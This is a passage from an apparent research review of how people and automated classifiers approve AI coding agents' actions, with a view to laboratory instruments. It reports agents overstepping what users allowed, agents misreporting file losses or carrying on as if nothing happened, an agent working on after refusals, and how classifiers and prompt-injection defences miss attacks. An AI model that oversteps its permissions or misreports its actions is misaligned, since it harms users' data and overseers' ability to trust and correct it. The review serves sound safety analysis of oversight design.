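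Risk experts might also disagree on the labels. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among reviewers who marked 125 agent actions by hand, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some laboratory rules, such as a maximum temperature, leave little room for disagreement. Reviewers are more likely to disagree about whether an agent should have run an extra control without asking, as in the airport example.

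### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's experiment has by far the largest sample and the least published detail. A research vendor recruited 1,053 people for what it described as a coding study. They used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in an environment set up for the experiment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

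By Anthropic's account, people stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The company's classifier, an automatic reviewer built on a model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 that a person had approved, and people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Those figures are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
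| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Having them review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, which is hardly worth their time. People who saw only a few prompts a day might read them more carefully, but this experiment didn't test that.

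The 89% is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in this test. A program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports both figures for Caper, an automatic approver that judges commands by their effects. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of their harmless counterparts.

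Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the result. The post announces that the classifier will replace manual approval as the default for most subscribers, and it advertises higher output for teams that switch. Anthropic had already blamed approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, five months before the experiment appeared. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and small choices in the analysis would be unlikely to produce a gap of 75 points, but the choice of commands could matter a great deal. The classifier targets irreversible and destructive actions, so the test would have favored it if the planted commands were clear examples of these.

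The setting may also have made people look more careless than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a sensible person might approve a command in a throwaway environment that they would refuse on a company server. Their level of skill isn't entirely clear either. The term in the post's text is "paid professional testers", but the chart caption has "paid developers", according to Willison (2026). Willison, who has criticized agent security for years, accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the commands still got through, and wants independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

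### Tired reviewers or uninformative prompts

People who design approval gates usually blame poor review on approval fatigue, but the approval prompt may instead lack the information a careful reader would need. The cause matters because a laboratory would address fatigue by asking for approval less often, and missing information by showing more each time.

The best evidence for fatigue is Anthropic's figures by session length. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That is a large relative drop, but reviewers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If everyone had kept up the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, leaving 874 approved. Anthropic doesn't report how many people were in each group, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly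 from the start, in which case the effect of fatigue would be smaller still.

The approval-screen experiment points clearly to missing information as a reason people approve unsafe actions. Participants made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, which is unlikely to have tired them, yet they approved 55% of unsafe proposals with the conventional prompt. Showing more evidence on the screen lowered that rate considerably, but people who saw the full log still approved about a third.

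Yan's results don't fit either explanation well. Sorting the prompts cut their number from 18 to 10, but people were no better at blocking overreach, so tiredness probably wasn't the main problem. The prompts also stated the amount, the recipient or the data in plain language to people who knew the task. The full-review group spent about eight seconds on each action. Many of them may have read the request, understood it and not minded.

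Other research supports the view that people can review badly without being tired. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people each completed three tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. The session took about 40 minutes and contained no long run of prompts. With a single warning notice at the start, only 8.6% of responses mentioned anything odd. Alerts that interrupted the work raised this to 25%. Technical professionals did no better than everyone else.

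*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people supervising a coding agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a fault that failed the automatic checks, and sometimes introduced one that passed them. Useful evidence was available, but participants had to look for it. They readily caught the faults that failed the checks but often missed those that passed, while feeling highly confident, because they made only general checks or misread the evidence they found. An agent that sets a plausible but wrong temperature would produce this second kind of fault.

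Fatigue could still have begun before the session. *When information security depends on font size*, a study of security warnings, describes habituation, in which people respond less to something they have seen repeatedly. This can happen even with a new warning if it resembles older ones. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had presumably clicked through thousands of software prompts before they arrived, so even their first prompt of the day may have felt familiar. Habit would then partly explain the early 17%, and neither a screen redesign nor a rest break would quickly undo it.

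The rarity of bad commands is a third possible explanation, and it fits the difference between the experiments rather well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of visual search, cites background evidence that people miss far more targets when targets are scarce. Miss rates have risen from 10% to 30–40% in experiments that changed only how often a target appeared. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices. Half the proposals in the approval-screen experiment were unsafe, and 39% of the actions in Yan's day were overreach, whereas the testers encountered only one bad command in a whole session. Reading a command differs from searching an image, so the effect may not be the same size, but it probably runs in the same direction.

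These causes also work together. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which coding agents mishandled files, and problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. The paper argues that prompts that are both frequent and uninformative drive people to approve everything.

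Improving the approval screen can worsen reviewer fatigue if the new screen takes longer to review. At the median speeds in the approval-screen experiment, a hundred conventional prompts would take about 27 minutes and a hundred ledger screens about 55. If reviewers tire, the ledger screen will lose some of its benefit over the day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* makes a related argument with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, sending more actions to the reviewer can make the system less safe, because the extra prompts use up attention needed for the dangerous ones. The results come from simulation, not observation of people, but the reasoning holds for any reviewer whose attention runs down.

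A laboratory should probably first cut the number of prompts by setting fixed limits for whatever software can decide, then use the time saved for more detailed screens on the few requests that remain. The rarity of bad requests needs a separate measure. In the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, made people more willing to report a target when targets became rare again. A laboratory could apply this by adding obviously wrong but harmless requests to the queue, having software block them, and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

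### No laboratory staff took part

None of the three experiments tested laboratory staff or involved a physical instrument. The closest laboratory study is the AutoLabs test by Panapitiya and colleagues, which involved a single engineer. It measured how people and an agent write a procedure together, not how people answer an approval prompt.

Expertise gave little protection in the studies of compromised agents and rare targets. Chemists might still do better because they know their materials, would be standing near the consequences, and might run slow experiments that produce ten requests a day instead of a hundred an hour. But a chemist can't see from a prompt whether somebody refilled the wrong bottle, so missing information could be a bigger problem at a bench than in an inbox.

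A proper laboratory version would need more people than a single group is likely to have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the log and the ledger, researchers would need about 460 unsafe proposals per screen. At six proposals per person, that is 77 reviewers for each screen, compared with the 20 in the original study. They would need more reviewers if each person's decisions tend to be similar. With one unsafe request per session, which is realistically rare, they would need 460 sessions per screen. Several laboratories would have to pool their staff, or run the test quietly for months alongside ordinary work.

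## How people and automated reviewers handle approvals in everyday use

Most of the evidence on approvals outside experiments comes from coding agents, which request permission to run commands on a user's computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026. In 15 of them, the agent can wait for a person to approve an action.

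Most of the 15 ask about one command or call at a time. They differ more in when they ask and how much they show:

| Product | What a person approves | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Actions | Each call to an outside service | Little more than "Allow this action?" |
| Manus | Each terminal command | Little more than "Allow this action?" |
| Claude Code, in its default mode at the time | Each shell command or file edit | The raw command, or the changed lines of the file |
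| Gemini CLI | Requests for wider access | The command and why it is risky |
| GitHub Copilot, agent mode | Actions that would leave the sandbox | A summary, with details on demand |
| Devin | The plan, then the finished code | The plan, then the changed lines |

Approval screens show the most detail for rarer requests, such as approving Devin's plans, and usually explain the least for everyday requests to run a command. The raw command can be enough for the hotplate, where the chemist would at least see the number 90, but not for one of the Korean robot's 34 wash commands.

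Many products offer an "always allow" option alongside "allow" and "deny", which approves the same kind of action from then on. Each use of it expands the agent's permissions, and Wang and colleagues found only two products that help users narrow them again. In a laboratory, someone who clicked "always allow" for heating a flask of water would also have allowed the agent to heat the flask when it held ethanol.

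### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic has published figures on how people respond to permission prompts in Claude Code. Users approve 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point either turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules allow any program written in a language such as Python.

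The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still receive. Anthropic accepts that most of these concern safe, routine commands, but thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that many people click without reading. That may well be true, but the rate alone can't show it. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, d the share of bad requests that a reviewer refuses, and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. Then

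approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − d)

If 10 requests in 1,000 are bad, an attentive reviewer might refuse nine of them, along with 21 harmless ones where another approach seemed better, and approve the other 970. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 970, but will usually stop none of the bad ones. When bad requests are rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how often people turn down harmless requests.

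The automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves nearly everything, yet it caught most bad requests in a test. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this reviewer, a second agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed review, and the reviewer approved 713, or 99%. In a separate test with synthetic cases of overreach, it refused 90.3%. Nobody could have predicted this refusal rate from the approval rate, though real overreach may be harder to spot than synthetic cases.

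Anthropic's planted-command experiment is much better evidence of poor review than the 97% figure, because researchers can judge a reviewer only if they know which requests were bad.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely. They probably do, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one wastes little effort because the work hasn't started. Someone may reject a safe plan after thinking of a better one. The rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people stop, though it does suggest that they read plans and have opinions about them. This is mildly encouraging for laboratories that ask researchers to approve a plan or a set of campaign limits, provided that software then holds the agent to what they approved.

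People seem to require fewer approvals as they gain experience with an agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users approve actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have moved from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. That would work less well in a laboratory, where a pump may empty a bottle before anyone can stop it.

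### What collected complaints can and can't show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports. Failures in user review played a part in 105 of them, mistakes by the model in 168, and weaknesses in the harness in 218. These groups overlap, so in many cases a reviewer would have been the last of several protections to fail.

One kind of uninformative prompt shows only the name of the script to be run. The request looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the file contains. Laboratories would have the same problem with a prompt such as "Run calibration.py?". The Duke filter avoids this by simulating the script's contents and tying the permit to them.

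Among the reports that make clear whether the user recovered the files, 40% describe a permanent total or partial loss, and another 29% describe a recovery that took substantial effort. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it made false claims about what had happened. A user who relied on the agent's messages would have missed the problem in most of these cases.

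The accident rate can't be calculated from these reports, because people don't post about uneventful sessions and nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from. Most came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The collection also includes 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and GitHub Copilot in 28, but this may only reflect how many people use each product and where they complain.

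The same gap makes it impossible to calculate how much automatic approval adds to the risk. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with prompts off. These figures are close, but they can't show whether turning off prompts makes a difference, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, many users turn off prompts partway through a session, and a complaint may not mention the setting. A proper comparison would count all the sessions run with and without prompts, and how many of each went wrong. A laboratory could collect these numbers for its own agent from the first day if it also logged the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

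### What developers say about their own reviewing

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and most vary how closely they read. About three-quarters look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected.

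A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another described a three-hour deadline that left no time to read anything. A click made in a hurry doesn't show that the person wants the same answer next time, so products that learn from past approvals can learn the wrong preference. The study warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

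Many participants still set firm limits. About 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control. Only 23% would never allow deletion. Nearly everyone was more willing to let an agent read than make changes. A laboratory could turn limits like these into fixed rules, so that tired staff don't have to enforce them.

An agent may also continue a task after a user refuses a request. After one interviewee refused several requests during debugging, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another route, but not always. The study recommends letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. With only a "deny" button, the hotplate's user can't specify whether they mean "not at 90 °C" or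 "do not heat this flask."

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about the code that agents produce and the actions they take along the way. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. That share is high partly because one kind was enough to count. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

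Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully weren't reliably more careful about approving its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. A laboratory shouldn't assume that a chemist who checks every spectrum will be equally careful with permission prompts.

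Awareness of danger didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more. The survey can't show that knowledge makes people careless, but it suggests that a safety talk would probably be a weak remedy.

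Sixty-five developers worked on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed, which makes them the group closest to laboratory work. They approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. They may rely on testing the code before it reaches any equipment, but there is no such testing stage when an agent controls an instrument directly.

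Both studies rely on self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are. The participants were also volunteers who happened to see an invitation. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks, suspiciously fast answers and a few self-declared bots.

### A classifier takes over the routine approvals

Anthropic's answer was to stop asking people about most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the replacement in March 2026 as a research preview. The company's Anthropic engineering post from the same month explains how it handles a proposed action:

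1. Fixed rules let some routine actions through, such as reading a file.
2. For riskier actions, the harness sends a classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own prose and the results that tools have returned.
3. A quick first stage answers yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about it and can overrule the block.
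5. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person. If the agent is running without a screen where it could ask someone, the process ends.

Keeping the agent's prose from the classifier extends the separation between text and tool calls to the reviewer. An agent might write that the user has already approved a deletion, and a classifier that read the claim could wrongly allow it. Anthropic also tested a version that included the agent's prose and the tool results, which caught less overreach. A version with only the tool calls missed the fewest bad actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

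This design is fairly well suited to catching the hotplate error, because the classifier would receive the chemist's request for 60 °C and the call for 90 °C without the reassuring sentence in between. But if the chemist had only asked the agent to follow a supplier's protocol, the classifier couldn't check the temperature, because the correct value would be in a file whose contents it never receives. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation. When a call names a computing job that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or made it up.

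### How often the classifier is wrong

The March post gives error rates for three sets of actions:

| | Safe actions blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Overreach missed, of 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system usable by clearing most false alarms. Out of 10,000 ordinary calls, the first stage flags about 850, and the second releases all but 40. But the second stage also releases some dangerous calls, so the share of missed overreach more than doubles. If a false alarm takes a laboratory a minute to check and a missed error could destroy the last of a sample, the laboratory might prefer to keep only the stricter first stage and send the calls it flags to a person.

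The 17% figure is more important but less certain. It amounts to about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier might also find harder to catch.

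In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. Similarly, "Clear the sample rack" leaves it unclear whether to remove a tube that nobody can replace. Wang and colleagues argue that better models can't fully solve this problem because the missing information is in the user's head, and Anthropic's finding supports their argument. Their claim that no deployed system trusts a model alone to judge safety is less accurate now. Claude Code and Codex both keep some fixed rules and can return decisions to a person, but a model alone now decides most of the risky actions that reach review.

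In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that 81.0% of unauthorized actions were missed. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to a fundamentally different workload, not to an error in those figures.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the share of synthetic attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a rate for ordinary use, since the attacks were much more malicious than anything the agent does unprompted.

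The company also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks, or about two in 2,160 attempts. Because nearly every attack failed without the classifier, the test could barely measure how much protection the classifier adds. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence about automated review in general. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when Codex had full access and in 5.83% with Auto-review, although the sandbox that comes with Auto-review may account for part of the improvement.

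The classifier also did better in everyday sessions, but the comparison has major limitations. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, their share of serious cases would look lower even if serious harm was just as common overall.

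### From an option to the default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most of its other Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, unless someone has set another default. Many users now have to switch on approval for each command if they want it.

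Trębacz and colleagues estimate that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In their snapshot, Auto-review refused seven actions. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and asked the user about the other three.

Fewer interruptions could make the remaining ones more useful. People miss rare targets, and bad requests are probably less rare among those that come after several blocks. People might also pay more attention to each question if they got three a week instead of 700. But someone who hasn't followed the session will need time to work out what the agent was trying to do. Neither company has published a test of how well people handle these decisions.

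Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business or its customers depend on. In its March post, it said more bluntly that auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. People caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did in an experiment, but the advice still makes sense if careful review of a few important changes works better than clicking through a long series of prompts. That seems likely, though the experiment didn't test it.

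Most laboratory instruments belong on the high-stakes side of that line. The classifier's standard rules cover dangers like deleted data, leaked secrets and weakened security, but not laboratory dangers such as heating a liquid past its boiling point. An organization can add its own rules, but the classifier can't apply a rule against boiling an open flask without information about what the flask contains. If that information comes from a sensor or an inventory system, the harness removes it before the classifier decides.

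A laboratory would also have to change what happens when an unattended agent reaches its limit of blocked actions. Ending the agent's process is usually harmless when it is working on code, because the files stay as they are, but a laboratory would also need a safe way to stop a reaction in progress.
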